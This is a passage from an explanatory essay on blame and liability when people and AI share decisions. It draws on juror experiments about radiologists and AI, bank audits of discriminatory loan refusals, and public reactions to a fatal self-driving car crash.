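The percentages are less useful because participants read a short description, while real jurors hear witnesses and have to agree on a verdict. The medical news outlet AJMC (2026) notes that the follow-up cannot predict real outcomes, and that nobody knows whether reading a scan twice would help a radiologist when the AI also misses the abnormality. A hospital can reasonably conclude that jurors may care about the order in which a radiologist and an AI read a scan, but not that changing the order would reduce its losses in court by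 22 percentage points.

The lending experiments offer a warning for managers. If an audit finds discriminatory refusals and the loan officer readily accepts the blame, the bank may retrain the officer and never examine the model. Nyilasy and colleagues recommend that organisations record how they reach each decision and make clear who can override the AI. The bank should also test the model after such an incident, even if the officer has accepted the blame.

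How people react does not determine who ought to answer. Feier and colleagues point out that people can punish each other without moral justification. They cite the case of Elaine Herzberg, who was killed by a self-driving car, after which some Arizonans attacked other self-driving cars and harassed passengers unconnected with the crash. Participants in Oexl's experiment punished intermediaries who could not have been fair, and those in the Delft study blamed drivers they knew had little chance of avoiding a crash. Porter and colleagues' conditions for moral blame require a real choice, which the intermediaries did not have and the drivers had only to a limited degree.

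Juries are a special case because the law gives their judgment authority. If jurors find that a radiologist was careless, the radiologist is liable, even if the jurors reached that verdict for a bad reason. For example, they may blame the radiologist because they know the AI was right, even though the radiologist had no way to know that. The defence can reduce this risk by telling jurors how often the AI's warnings are false alarms.
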